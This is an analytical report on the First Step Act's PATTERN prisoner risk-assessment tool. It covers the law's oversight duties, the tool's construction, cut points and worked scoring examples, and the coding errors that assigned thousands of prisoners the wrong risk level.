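# What Legal Mandates for Risk Tools Show About Governing Algorithms After Deployment

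## The First Step Act and the risk tool it required

The First Step Act is a United States law on federal prisons and sentencing. President Trump signed it on December 21, 2018, after Congress had argued for several years over how to shrink the federal prison population while keeping the public safe. The Congressional Research Service's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2019) divides the law into three main parts: a system for assessing the risks and needs of federal prisoners, changes to the penalties for some federal offenses, and the renewal of the Second Chance Act of 2007, a law on prisoners' return to society.

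The First Step Act required the Attorney General to develop a way of estimating how likely each federal prisoner is to reoffend after release, and required the Bureau of Prisons, the Justice Department agency that runs the federal prisons, to apply it to everyone in its custody. The resulting tool is PATTERN, short for Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. A companion instrument, SPARC-13, assesses 13 needs, such as education or substance use, and staff are supposed to use both when they place people in programs. About 42,000 people left federal prison in 2024. GAO's *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 audit report, reports Bureau figures showing that roughly 45 percent of the people the Bureau releases are rearrested or return to federal prison within three years.

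Congress also required yearly testing, correction of disparities, outside advice, reports and audits once the tool is in use. Experience since 2018 therefore bears on how far a legislature can control an algorithm after deployment by writing duties into a statute, a question that newer laws on artificial intelligence also raise.

The Attorney General is responsible for designing, testing and revising the system. The National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the Justice Department's research agency, developed PATTERN in 2019 and commissions the yearly tests. The Bureau applies the tool, mostly through case managers in its prisons. An Independent Review Committee of outside experts advised the Attorney General for a limited time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviews the whole arrangement every two years. All of these except the committee and GAO are part of the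 Justice Department, so the department that built the tool also applies it, commissions its tests and decides whether the results call for a change.

### A points scale with four levels

The current version of PATTERN adds up points from 15 items. Four are static factors, which a prisoner cannot change, such as criminal history. The other 11 are dynamic factors, which can change during a sentence, such as misconduct reports or completed programs. The distinction is not always clear. GAO lists age at the time of assessment as static but notes that a person's score may fall with age.

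PATTERN then converts the total into a risk level of minimum, low, medium or high, using cut points, the scores that separate the levels. It estimates both general recidivism (any new arrest or return to federal prison) and violent recidivism (a new arrest for an act of violence). It has separate scales and cut points for men and women because their risk factors differ.

PATTERN's points and cut points stay fixed until the department issues a new version. It has done so several times since 2019, and version 1.3 has been in force since May 2022. Staff calculated each reassessment by hand until August 2021.

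Although the tool is fixed and does not learn, it has much of what makes AI hard to govern in use. Since August 2021, staff have pressed a button to have software calculate the result from data in SENTRY, the Bureau's records system. A wrong entry in SENTRY can now affect a score without anyone doing the calculation by hand. The prison population changes while the points stay the same, so a scale that predicted well for one group of released prisoners may predict badly for a later one. The department can also change the status of many prisoners at once by moving a cut point, even though nothing about those prisoners has changed. These problems would be harder to trace in a system that learned.

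### What a score decides

A prisoner's risk level mainly affects how soon they can leave prison. Under the U.S. Congress' *First Step Act of 2018* (2018), eligible prisoners earn time credits, which are days that count toward an earlier move to supervised release (the period under a probation officer after prison) or to prerelease custody (serving the last part of a sentence in a halfway house or at home). They earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of successful participation in approved programs or activities, or 15 days if they are at minimum or low risk and their risk has not gone up over two consecutive assessments. Over 360 days of participation, a prisoner earns 120 days of credit at the lower rate and 180 at the higher, a difference of about two months per year.

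Congress tied the credits to participation, but the Bureau awards them for time in what it calls earning status. A prisoner enters that status after arriving at the assigned prison and completing the self-assessments of needs, and leaves it by, for example, declining a recommended program or going into disciplinary segregation. GAO notes that a prisoner can therefore earn credits without taking part in a program. Under this practice, risk level determines whether an eligible prisoner earns 10 days or 15.

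The risk level also affects how prisoners can use their credits. Someone at minimum or low risk at the last two reassessments qualifies for transfer to prerelease custody once the credits equal the rest of the sentence. Someone at medium or high risk must petition the warden, who has to find that the prisoner would not be a danger to society, has made a good-faith effort to lower the risk through programs, and is unlikely to reoffend. To approve the petition, the warden must therefore make a prediction at odds with the one the department's own tool has just produced. Congress set no deadline for the warden's answer and provided no appeal. The drafting is also untidy, because the petition clause mentions supervised release but sits under the rule for prerelease custody. The separate rule for supervised release, which can start up to 12 months early, requires a minimum or low level at the last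 reassessment and does not provide for a petition.

Many prisoners cannot earn or apply credits. Congress listed 68 offenses or groups of offenses that bar a person from earning them, including most homicide offenses, terrorism, sexual abuse, and some drug and immigration offenses. A prisoner with a final deportation order may earn credits but cannot apply them. For everyone else, the score also has smaller uses. Medium- and high-risk prisoners get priority for programs that aim to reduce reoffending, and the Bureau should house people of similar risk together where practicable.

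Four Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee objected that, under an earlier version of the bill, prisoners could work for credits and then learn at the end that a risk assessment kept them from redeeming the credits. Their dissenting views appear with the committee's report, *Formerly Incarcerated Reenter Society Transformed Safely Transitioning Every Person Act* (2018). The petition route in the enacted law only partly answers that objection, because the prisoner still needs a warden's agreement.

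### How to read a claim that the tool is accurate

The tool can make two kinds of error, which harm different people. A false positive is a person the tool places above a cut point who would not have reoffended. That prisoner earns credits more slowly and has to petition to use them. A false negative is a person the tool places below the cut point who does reoffend, possibly after leaving prison early. The false positive rate is the share of all non-reoffenders placed above the cut point, and the false negative rate is the share of all reoffenders placed below it.

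Another measure, the AUC, leaves cut points aside and looks only at how well the scores rank people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. A coin toss gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. (The letters stand for "area under the curve", after the graph that statisticians use to compute it.)

Suppose five people leave prison. Two of them, with risk scores of 30 and 50, reoffend. The other three, with scores of 10, 20 and 40, do not. Pairing each reoffender with each non-reoffender gives six pairs, and the reoffender has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If the line between low and medium risk is set at 45, no non-reoffender is above it, so the false positive rate is zero, but one of the two reoffenders is below it, so the false negative rate is 50 percent. Moving the line down to 25 changes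 the two rates to 33 percent and zero but leaves the AUC at 0.83.

An official who reports only the AUC leaves out who bears the errors. That depends on where the cut points are set, which for PATTERN also determines who earns 15 days and who must ask the warden.

### The duties, and what each one fixes

The main provisions are now sections 3631 to 3635 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, the collected federal statutes. Their core wording has not changed. Section 3632, which covers the system and the credits, has the same main duties and rates in the official U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, in a file dated September 2025, and in Counsel Stack's *Development of risk and needs assessment system*, a legal database's copy that runs through Public Law 119-99. The table lists the deadline, standard and end date Congress attached to each duty. It has no column for remedies because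 Title I, the part of the Act that created the system, names no consequence for an official who misses a deadline or falls short of a standard.

| Duty | Deadline | Standard | End date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Develop and publish the system | 210 days after enactment | "Objective and statistically validated" method; four risk levels | Done once |
| Reassess prisoners | At least yearly for those who take part in programs; "more frequent" at medium or high risk with under five years left | Factors that can change in prison | None |
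| Review, validate and publish the system | Every year | Statistical validation, with no minimum accuracy | None |
| Revise the system to reduce disparities | None | "To the greatest extent possible" | None |
| Audit the Bureau's use of the system | Every year | "Appropriate and consistent" use | None |
| Consult the Independent Review Committee | Committee in place 30 days after enactment | Consultation only | Two years after the system's release |
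| Report to Congress | Yearly, starting two years after enactment | A list of contents | After five years |
| Undergo GAO audits | Within two years of implementation, then every two years | Eight subjects to examine | None |

The Department of Justice met the 210-day deadline, publishing the system on the due date, July 19, 2019, in a report titled *The First Step Act of 2018*. Anyone could check whether the department had met the deadline, but the standard for the tool was much looser. "Statistically validated" could mean a test on any past group of prisoners, with any measure and any result above chance. Congress even allowed for validation during use, since the Bureau was to develop and validate the tool for reassessments while prisoners were already going through programs. The Bureau had another 180 days after the release, until January 15, 2020, to give every prisoner a first assessment.

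The Bureau's reassessment policy is stricter than the statute. It requires staff to reassess everyone every 180 days, and every 90 days in the last year before release. The statute also requires that prisoners at each risk level have "a meaningful opportunity to reduce their classification" while in prison, but Congress did not explain what makes an opportunity meaningful. Of the 48 programs and 73 activities that the Bureau listed in August 2025, GAO counts 10 programs and one activity whose completion lowers a score. The statute's wording does not settle whether 11 out of 121 is enough.

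The annual review has to cover changes to the system, recommendations about programs, statistical validation, a comparison of reoffending rates between groups, and a check that the system bases its risk assessments on dynamic indicators. Taken alone, that last requirement seems to rule out static factors. But the clause on reassessment and the definition of a risk tool both use the looser phrase "factors including" dynamic ones. The department kept four static items in PATTERN, a choice that the looser wording supports but the review requirement leaves open to dispute.

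The Act's duty on disparities is ambitious but imprecise. The Attorney General must compare "the rates of recidivism among similarly classified prisoners" to identify any unwarranted disparities, including those between demographic groups, and must then make whatever revisions the Attorney General "determines appropriate", including updates to ensure that the disparities "are reduced to the greatest extent possible". This wording covers one meaning of fairness, the absence of differential prediction, which occurs when, for example, Black and white prisoners with the same risk level reoffend at different rates. It does not clearly cover differential impact, which occurs when the tool places a much larger share of one group in the high level, because a tool can do this while people in each level reoffend at the same rate whatever their group.

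The clause also does not mention false positive rates, even though the House dissenters quoted civil rights groups' criticism that such tools misclassify African Americans more often than white or Hispanic people. The dissenters credited the bill's sponsors with adding the disparity review, the GAO audits and the warden's override, but called these safeguards untested and noted that the bill gave no access to judicial review. The enacted Title I also has no clause on judicial review of a score.

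The Act does not define "unwarranted" or set a standard for what is "possible." An Attorney General who concluded that reducing disparities further would make the tool too inaccurate could say that they had already been reduced as far as possible. Someone outside the department could disagree, but would find little in the text to judge that claim by.

The remaining two duties are reports to Congress and GAO audits. The reports must give recidivism rates by offense, sentence length, prison, program and assessed risk. They need not give rates by race or sex, though the separate annual review may consider both. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General's First Step Act Section 3634 Annual Report* (2020), the first of these reports, restates the schedule Congress set, which was yearly for five years, starting two years after enactment. The duty lapsed in 2025, before the department could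 supply all of the required figures. The GAO audits have no end date, and their eight subjects include whether the Attorney General is carrying out the annual review and whether reoffending rates differ between groups. GAO can recommend changes, but the Act gives it no power to order them.

### What the Attorney General got to choose

Section 3635 defines six terms, including two about dyslexia, which Congress wanted the Bureau to screen for. It does not define recidivism, although the system is meant to predict it.

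The choice of how to define reoffending can halve the measured rate, and the lawmakers had evidence of this. To show that reoffending was a serious problem, the House Judiciary Committee cited a Sentencing Commission study of 25,400 people who had left federal custody or gone onto probation in 2005. Within eight years, 49.3 percent had been rearrested, 31.7 percent had been reconvicted, and 24.7 percent had gone back to prison.

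The department chose a broad definition of recidivism: any new arrest by federal, state or local authorities, or a return to federal prison, within three years of release. Arrests are more common than convictions and show up sooner, which gives statisticians more data. But this definition also means that the tool is trained on what police do as well as what released prisoners do. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, the difference enters the outcome that PATTERN predicts, and comparing "rates of recidivism" will not reveal it. The Bureau describes the risk of recidivism as the likelihood that a person will keep engaging in unlawful behavior, but the tool uses the likelihood of arrest as a proxy for this.

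The U.S. Congress also let the Attorney General choose the tool's items, asking only that some be able to change in prison, and allowed the use of existing tools. It left the cut points to the Attorney General too. The statute names four risk levels but has no rule for where one ends and the next begins, how many prisoners each should hold, or what rate of reoffending counts as "low". This may be the most consequential gap, because the credit rules specify an exact number of days but depend on risk levels whose boundaries the department sets. An Attorney General could make credits easier or harder to use across the federal prisons by changing a cut point, without going back to Congress.

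There are decent reasons to leave such choices open. Legislators are badly placed to pick regression items, and a cut point fixed in statute would be very hard to correct after a bad validation result. But with this discretion, a lot depends on whoever is checking.

### The Independent Review Committee

The committee of outside experts was a late addition to the bill. The House Judiciary Committee sent a version to the House in May 2018, by a vote of 25 to 5 and without a hearing. That version required the Attorney General to consult five officials: the heads of the Bureau of Prisons, the Administrative Office of the United States Courts, the Office of Probation and Pretrial Services, the NIJ and the National Institute of Corrections. The enacted law keeps those five and adds the committee of outside experts to the list.

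Other differences point the same way. The House text gave the Attorney General 180 days to "develop and release" a system. The enacted text gave 210, required release on the department's public website, and made publication part of the annual review. In its explanation of the bill, the House committee wrote that people with expertise in risk assessment should review the tool before the Bureau used it, and that the Attorney General should make every effort to be transparent. Neither recommendation was in the bill's operative text, so neither would have been binding, but the enacted law made both into duties, at least in part. The final version also reduced the warden's role. Under the House text, the Bureau could have refused to transfer a low-risk prisoner based on a warden's finding about the prisoner's conduct since conviction. The disparity clause, the GAO audits and the five-year limit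 on reports remained essentially unchanged.

The NIJ had to choose a nonpartisan, nonprofit organization with expertise in risk assessment to host the committee, and the host had to appoint at least six members, all with expertise in risk assessment systems. Two had to have published peer-reviewed work on these systems, two had to be corrections practitioners who had developed and put into use a risk tool, one of them with experience inside the Bureau, and one had to be an expert in assessing how agencies implement such tools. Congress reserved no seat for a defense lawyer, a former prisoner or a specialist in discrimination, and wrote no conflict-of-interest rule for members.

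The committee's job was to assist the Attorney General, including by "reviewing and validating" the system, and the Bureau had to answer the committee's requests for information promptly. The law did not require the Attorney General to follow the committee's advice, publish it, or give reasons for rejecting it. The only report the committee had to send Congress, due in December 2020, was mainly about which offenses barred prisoners from credits and the age, race and sex of the people excluded, rather than the system itself.

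The law required the committee to exist within 30 days, by January 20, 2019, but funding was delayed. Congress had authorized $75 million a year for this part of the Act, but an authorization only permits later spending, and the spending law of February 15, 2019 supplied no money for it. As NIJ (2021) explains, federal law barred the institute from choosing a host before funds were available. The department found unspent balances from earlier years, and the appropriations subcommittees approved their use on April 2. On April 8, with no time for the usual competition, the department announced that the Hudson Institute, a think tank, would be the host. The committee's deadline had passed 78 days earlier, and the system was due in 102 days.

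Congress also gave the committee a short term, ending it two years after the system's release. Counting from July 19, 2019, the committee ended on July 19, 2021. The two years could arguably run from January 16, 2020, when the department published an updated system, which would move the end to January 2022, but the text refers only to the system's release. On either count, the committee ended before version 1.3 of PATTERN took effect in May 2022. On the earlier date, it also ended before the department published its second yearly validation in December 2021. The duty to consult the committee has no end date of its own, and section 3632 of the U.S. Code still directs the Attorney General to develop the system in consultation with it.

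## How the tool was built and scored

A few outside researchers made most of the design choices that Congress left open, and they had about ten weeks to do it. In the spring of 2019 the NIJ hired Zachary Hamilton and Grant Duwe, who had published on recidivism tools, and Alex Kigerl assisted them. They received the Bureau's data in early May, and the Department of Justice released PATTERN on July 19. The department's July 2019 report describes their method, and the department's January 2020 update describes a revision, version 1.2. Hamilton and Kigerl also presented the work in *Tailoring to a mandate*, published in *Justice Quarterly*.

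The developers and the department could design the tool as they liked, provided it had four risk levels, used some dynamic factors, and was statistically validated.

### The starting point and the sample

The developers began with an existing tool. The Bureau already scored prisoners on BRAVO, an instrument from the 1970s that predicts misconduct in prison and helps staff assign security levels. Its researchers had recently reweighted BRAVO to predict reoffending and named the new version BRAVO-R. State and federal officials who briefed the department on their own tools advised it to develop and test a tool on the population the tool would score, which was a reason to use an instrument designed for federal prisoners. Because Congress had stressed factors that can change, the developers added items on programs.

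The data covered 278,940 people who left federal prison between 2009 and 2015, along with their arrests over the next three years. The data excluded people the government planned to deport. The developers also needed several items from the version of BRAVO in use since September 2006, so they dropped everyone without them, leaving 222,970 people. Of these, 47 percent reoffended under the broad measure, general recidivism, and 15 percent were arrested for a violent offense.

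The BRAVO requirement mostly removed people who had entered prison before September 2006, so the sample includes almost nobody released in 2009 after more than three years in prison. PATTERN therefore rests on less evidence about long-term prisoners than its sample size suggests. The loss of accuracy may be small. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) used substitute items to score people released in 2016 whom the same rule had excluded, and the AUCs were within 0.01 of the main results.

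### From prison records to points

The developers took their candidate items from records the Bureau already kept, mostly in SENTRY. This was quick, but it limited the tool to what staff had recorded about people who left prison years earlier. A program the Bureau introduced in 2020 could not lower a score, because nobody in the sample had taken it. This helps explain why so few of the Bureau's approved programs do.

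They then turned each measure into ordered categories. Age, for example, became six bands numbered 0 to 5. The statistical model gave each item a single weight per step, so every move up one age band counts the same. The equal steps are an assumption and may not match how risk falls with age.

To choose items and weights, the developers used boosted regression, which builds a prediction in many small steps, each correcting some of the error left by the steps before. They combined it with k-fold validation, in which they split the data into parts, fitted the model on all but one, tested it on the remaining part, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. The scale for each outcome included only items that helped to predict that outcome. Many risk tools weight every item equally, but the developers gave items different weights because earlier research had found this more accurate.

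The last step was to multiply the weights by 100 and round them. The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) gives an example from the men's general scale. The model assigned age a weight of 0.07 per band, which became 7 points, so the six age bands carry 0, 7, 14, 21, 28 and 35 points.

The developers fitted the model on 149,269 people released from 2009 to 2013 and tested it on 73,701 released in 2014 and 2015. Testing on later releases made sense because in practice the tool always scores people who will leave after the people in its data. PATTERN's AUC for general recidivism was 0.80 for men and 0.79 for women, while BRAVO-R's was 0.77 for both on the same people. This gain of 0.02 to 0.03 is a fairer measure of what the new work added than the department's claim that PATTERN was 15 percent more predictive than other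 American tools. The 15 percent figure compares AUCs from different populations.

### Why there are four scales

PATTERN has separate general and violent scales for men and for women, though Congress did not ask for either split. The department kept separate scales for men and women despite a complaint that doing so raised constitutional concerns. Men outnumbered women in the data by almost six to one, so a single scale would mostly reflect men, and other tools had tended to overstate the risk of women scored on a male model. The developers added the violent scale because a tool that predicts any reoffending may predict one kind badly.

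A prisoner gets a level on each of the two scales for their sex, and the higher level counts. In practice, the general scale mostly determines the final level. Reviewers found that among people released in 2014 and 2015, the violent scale alone moved only 1.1 percent of men and 0.3 percent of women from the lower two levels to the upper two. Those figures predate a 2022 change to the general scale's cut points.

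The department also chose to have the tool predict arrests, although some commenters wanted it to predict convictions. The department replied that about half of the reconviction data was missing, because states report court outcomes unevenly and the Bureau cannot compel them to improve their reporting. It also wanted to keep a definition that other federal agencies use, so that it could compare results over time.

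### Where the first cut points came from

The developers set the cut points relative to the average rate of reoffending, which was 47 percent for general recidivism and 15 percent for violent recidivism. The low level was supposed to end at the score where a person's chance of general recidivism was about 24 percent, half the average. The minimum level ended at 10 percent, and the high level began at 80 percent. For violent recidivism, the cutoffs were 12 percent for low, 5 percent for minimum and 33 percent for high.

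The tool's developers tested nearly a dozen sets of cut points. The department said its choice balanced public safety with letting as many people as possible earn early release, an aim Attorney General William Barr repeated in his letter introducing the report. Statistics can estimate how many people would qualify under each set of cut points and how many of them would reoffend, but how to balance the two aims is a policy judgment.

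The developers used the same average rates for both sexes so that a woman would not be rated high risk just for being riskier than other women. The table gives the resulting risk levels for the test group, in percent.

| Level | Share of all | Share of men | Share of women | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum | 20 | 17 | 38 | 9 | 1 |
| Low | 28 | 25 | 42 | 31 | 6 |
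| Medium | 17 | 18 | 14 | 51 | 13 |
| High | 35 | 40 | 6 | 73 | 30 |

These results seem inconsistent with the stated rule. If everyone at the low level had at most a 24 percent chance of reoffending, about 24 percent or fewer should have reoffended, but 31 percent did. If the high level began at 80 percent, more than 80 percent of that group should have reoffended, but 73 percent did. An outsider could not recompute the cut points from the published explanation.

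### What changed in January 2020

The department revised PATTERN after advice from the Independent Review Committee and public comments. It dropped two items, age at first conviction and voluntary surrender (whether the person reported to prison without an escort), because they might carry racial bias. It added two items that reward time without misconduct, so that recent good behavior would count. It widened the list of programs that lower a score, merged vocational courses with prison factory work, and stopped counting misconduct from earlier prison terms. These changes produced the 15 items that PATTERN still uses.

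The department put the loss of accuracy at about one percent and accepted it with the committee's agreement. The AUC for general recidivism fell from 0.80 to 0.79 for men and from 0.79 to 0.78 for women. For violent recidivism it stayed at 0.77 for one sex and 0.78 for the other, but the department's documents are inconsistent about which is which.

The effect on risk levels is less clear. The January update has no new table of how many people fall into each level. The highest score in the low level on the men's general scale fell from 33 points to 30, but the scoring had changed too, so the two cutoffs are not comparable. The National Institute of Justice counted 36,804 men at the low level in November 2020, roughly 30 percent of the men in custody, compared with 25 percent in the table above. But people in prison on a given day have longer sentences on average than people leaving it, so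 this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the revision.

The new weights also partly undermined the aim of rewarding effort. On the men's general scale, the maximum deduction for completed programs fell from 12 points to 8, while the maximum addition for criminal history rose from 30 to 40. This probably happened because criminal history overlaps with age at first conviction, and removing an item from a regression shifts some of its weight to related items.

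Critics doubted that prisoners could lower their risk level in practice, and the department answered with worked examples. In one, a 25-year-old man with a five-year sentence for drug trafficking enters prison with a score of 57, which is high risk. He earns a high school equivalency certificate, finishes residential drug treatment and more than ten other programs, stays out of trouble, and leaves with a score of 21, which is low risk. Of the 36 points he loses, 14 come from getting older. If he instead completed three programs and one work program and had two minor infractions, he would leave with a score of 32, two points too high for the low level.

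### The current points

The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) reproduces the points for version 1.3, which the Justice Department built after reviewers found coding errors in version 1.2. The table shows the most points each item can add to a score or, if the number is negative, subtract from it. A dash means the scale does not use the item.

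| Item | Men, general | Men, violent | Women, general | Women, violent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age at assessment | 35 | 20 | 30 | 5 |
| Criminal history points | 40 | 15 | 40 | 5 |
| Current violent offense | 5 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Sex offense conviction | 2 | – | – | – |
| History of violence | 7 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| History of escapes | 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| All incident reports | 3 | 3 | 3 | – |
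| Serious incident reports | 3 | 3 | – | – |
| Time since last incident report | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Time since last serious report | – | – | 3 | 3 |
| Refusal to pay restitution or support | 2 | – | 3 | 1 |
| Education | −2 | −2 | −6 | −2 |
| Drug program status | −6 | −3 | −9 | −3 |
| Programs completed | −12 | −4 | −8 | −4 |
| Work programs completed | −2 | −2 | −4 | −2 |

The department classifies the first four items as static. On the men's general scale, they account for 82 of a possible 109 points. Although most of PATTERN's items are dynamic, most of its points therefore come from static ones. The Act requires factors that can change, but it does not specify whether to count items or points.

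Some dynamic items also give credit for things other than effort. A man with no recorded drug problem gets the full 6 points off the general scale, while a man who completes residential treatment gets only 4. The record of a drug problem comes from BRAVO, which the department acknowledged in January 2020 also flags people with drug convictions, including dealers who do not use drugs. The department promised a better measure once a central database had one.

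### One prisoner's score

A hypothetical 39-year-old man is scored on the men's scales. He has 4 to 6 criminal history points and a high school degree. PATTERN counts his current offense as violent, but the offense does not bar him from earning credits. He has a drug problem on record and has not had treatment. He has completed no programs, and staff found him guilty of one minor infraction last month. He has no earlier record of violence or escape, and he keeps up his payments. A year later, he has completed one program and had no more infractions.

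| Item | General, before | General, after | Violent, before | Violent, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age 39, then 40 | 21 | 21 | 12 | 12 |
| Criminal history | 16 | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Current violent offense | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| One incident report | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Time since that report | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| High school degree | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Programs completed | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 |
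| Total | 44 | 38 | 27 | 23 |
| Level | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

On the general scale, scores from 6 to 39 are low risk and scores from 40 to 54 are medium. On the violent scale, low is 8 to 24 and medium is 25 to 31. The higher of the two levels counts, so to reach low risk he has to be at 39 or below on the general scale and 24 or below on the violent scale. If he had also committed a minor act of violence six years before, he would have 3 more points on the general scale and 6 more on the violent scale. He would then finish the year at 41 and 29, still at medium risk despite the same good conduct.

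His program and his clean year each take 3 points off his general score, and he needs both to get below 40. Turning 41 would have been enough by itself, because the next age band takes 7 points off the general score and 4 off the violent one. He would have gone from 44 to 37 and from 27 to 23, which is low risk. With the program and the clean year too, he would be at 31 and 19.

At medium risk he earns about 120 days of credit in a year, and at low risk up to about 180. The higher rate also requires that his risk has not gone up over two consecutive assessments. If his first low result meets this condition, the higher rate starts at once. If he needs two low results in a row, it starts about six months later, and he earns about 150 days in his first year at low risk. Either way, he needs a second low result to move to prerelease custody without a petition.

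### Equally accurate tools, different labels

Many different sets of points can predict about equally well, so a high AUC does not show that the developers picked the right one. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, measured how much this matters for RisCanvi, a risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They assembled records of 17,542 releases and looked for scales that, like PATTERN, add up whole-number weights. They required that progress in prison never raise a score, and searched for scales with similar error rates across age, sex and nationality. The search produced 78 scales whose error rate on the training data was within about one percentage point of the best they found. They then applied all 78 to 1,881 people released in 2019.

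The scales' weights differed a good deal, but two scales picked at random gave the same person the same label, reoffender or not, 91 percent of the time. All 78 scales agreed on nearly 70 percent of people. For the other 30 percent or so, the label depended on which scale the prison used, and most of these people scored close to the cutoff.

That is less arbitrariness than some earlier studies found with other data. But the 78 scales are only those the search found, and the fairness and progress requirements may have excluded others that would disagree more. RisCanvi's outcome, a return to prison within five years to serve a new sentence, also differs from PATTERN's. The study sorted people into two groups, whereas PATTERN has four levels and so three cutoffs that a person's score could fall near.

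Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest score that any of the scales produces, on the principle that doubt should favor the prisoner. In their test, this wrongly labeled 28 percent of non-reoffenders, compared with 43 percent for the original single scales, but it missed 31 percent of reoffenders, compared with 17 percent. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for reoffenders and non-reoffenders, barely changed, at about 70 percent. The rule mostly trades one kind of error for the other, so whether to adopt it is a policy question, like where to set a cut point.

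PATTERN's designers had similar freedom to choose. The department reported trying hundreds of combinations of items and weights before choosing one. If federal prisoners resemble Catalan ones in this respect, most would have received the same risk level under any of the good candidates, but people near a cut point, like the man at 38, might not have. Several candidates could have passed the validation that Congress required, so passing it does not justify choosing one of them over the others.

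The First Step Act does not ask the agency to publish the alternatives it tested, with the number of people whose level would differ, or set a rule for close cases, though a legislature could do either. Outside researchers cannot easily compare the alternatives themselves, because the department got the arrest records under agreements with the states that prohibit sharing them.

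## Scoring errors and the rebuilt version

Staff had been scoring prisoners with PATTERN for about half a year when, in August 2020, the National Institute of Justice hired two outside researchers, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, to carry out the first annual review. The researchers received the developers' data, code and supporting documents, and by the fall they had found that the tool in the code did not match the published description and that staff were using a third, slightly different version. The National Institute of Justice listed the errors in the review it released on January 20, 2021, and postponed the yearly validation until it had corrected them.

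### Typing errors in the published scales

The simplest errors were typing mistakes in the department's 2020 reports on version 1.2. The Bureau's manual and score sheets contained the same mistakes, so staff applied them to prisoners.

Three of the mistakes gave items the wrong number of points. On the women's violent scale, criminal history could add as many as 20 points instead of 10, because the figures were those of the men's violent scale. Medium risk on the women's scale began at 20, so a woman with the longest criminal record could reach it on that item alone. The other two mistakes concerned the time since a prisoner's last serious incident report, which could add as many as 6 points instead of 3 on the men's violent scale, and as many as 3 instead of 6 on the women's general scale. It looks as if someone swapped two neighboring columns.

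The fourth mistake was in the cut points for the men's general scale. Men who scored 9 or 10 counted as minimum risk, though the developers' analysis had put them at low risk. This made little difference to credits, because men at both levels earn them at the same rate.

### Items that measured the wrong thing

The errors in the developers' code were more serious. Staff generally scored an item according to its published description, but the code used to set the item's point value had measured something else.

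| Item | In the developers' code | In staff scoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age | Age at release | Age at assessment |
| Programs completed | Programs joined | Programs completed |
| Work programs | Each day of prison factory work counted as a program | Factory work counted as one program |
| Drug treatment | People who finished both kinds got credit only for the nonresidential kind | Credit for the residential kind, which is worth more |
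| Incident reports | All from the current prison term, except time before trial or in transit | Those from the last ten years, including time before trial or in transit |

As with age, the code measured eleven other items on the day a person left prison, but staff have to score people earlier. The gap matters most for drug treatment, which the Bureau tends to provide shortly before release. In the developers' data, about 21 percent of people had completed treatment by the time they left. In the corrected data that the National Institute of Justice published in December 2021, only 7 percent had done so by their last assessment.

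The developers had also meant to exclude people who died within three years of release, since they could not be rearrested, but included them by accident. The January 2021 review reported 1,618 such people, while the researchers who rebuilt the data removed only 42.

One wrongly measured item can change the weights of all the others, so the reviewers reran the developers' method with corrected items. This changed 37 of the 60 weights (15 items on each of four scales).

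An accuracy test would not have exposed these errors. The corrected version later had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78 on people released in the same years, slightly below those of version 1.2. The faulty tool may have looked better because its developers had tested it with information from the day of release. The reviewers found the errors by comparing the code with the published description, but the First Step Act does not mention checking the code.

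### How many people had the wrong level

To measure the effect, the reviewers and the Bureau's research office separately scored all 130,669 people in custody on November 28, 2020, once with version 1.2 as the Bureau was using it and once with a provisional version 1.3 that had the corrected weights. Their results agreed. The two versions gave different risk levels for 14,170 people, or 10.8 percent.

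About six in ten of these people moved between minimum and low or between medium and high, which does not change the rate at which a prisoner earns credits. The other 5,478 crossed the line between low and medium. Version 1.2 had rated 2,893 of them medium when the corrected weights made them low, and 2,585 low when the corrected weights made them medium or high. Errors in the two directions nearly cancel out, which makes them hard to see in population statistics, but an error in one prisoner's favor does not help another whom the tool wrongly rated medium. The figures include people whose offenses bar them from earning credits, who made up about half of all federal prisoners in early 2022, so the number who stood to lose credits was smaller.

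In January 2022, NPR reported in a story that appeared as WUNC's *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners* (2022) that about 14,000 people were in the wrong risk category and that the department would have to reevaluate them once Attorney General Merrick Garland approved a new version. The number was right, but it described the prison population of November 2020, and many of those people would have left by the time the story ran. NPR also wrongly reported that only minimum- and low-risk prisoners could qualify for the programs. Eligible prisoners at medium and high risk can also take part and earn credits, at the lower rate. The department encouraged this misunderstanding when the National Institute of Justice wrote in its December 2021 report that people in the upper two levels could not receive credits.

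Neither count included mistakes by the staff who added up the points. When the Bureau's researchers compared the levels staff had recorded with the levels a computer calculated from the same rules, more than 20 percent did not match. These mismatches involved more than 26,000 people, nearly twice as many as the faulty weights affected. Staff had entered only the final level in the computer system, so the researchers had to collect paper forms from regional offices to find the mistakes. Most were on complicated items, such as incident reports and programs, but some were on simple ones, such as whether a person had a sex offense conviction. Automation in 2021 removed this source of error.

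### The repair

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late January 2020 | Staff begin scoring with version 1.2 |
| Fall 2020 | Reviewers find the errors |
| January 20, 2021 | The National Institute of Justice publishes them |
| February to June 2021 | The Bureau moves to version 1.2-R, with the typing errors corrected |
| December 2021 | The National Institute of Justice publishes version 1.3, with new weights |
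| January 13, 2022 | The Bureau begins applying time credits, using version 1.2-R |
| April 2022 | The Attorney General adopts version 1.3 and new cut points |
| May 7, 2022 | Staff begin using version 1.3 |

The faulty weights were therefore in use for about 27 months, including more than 15 months after the department published the evidence that they were wrong.

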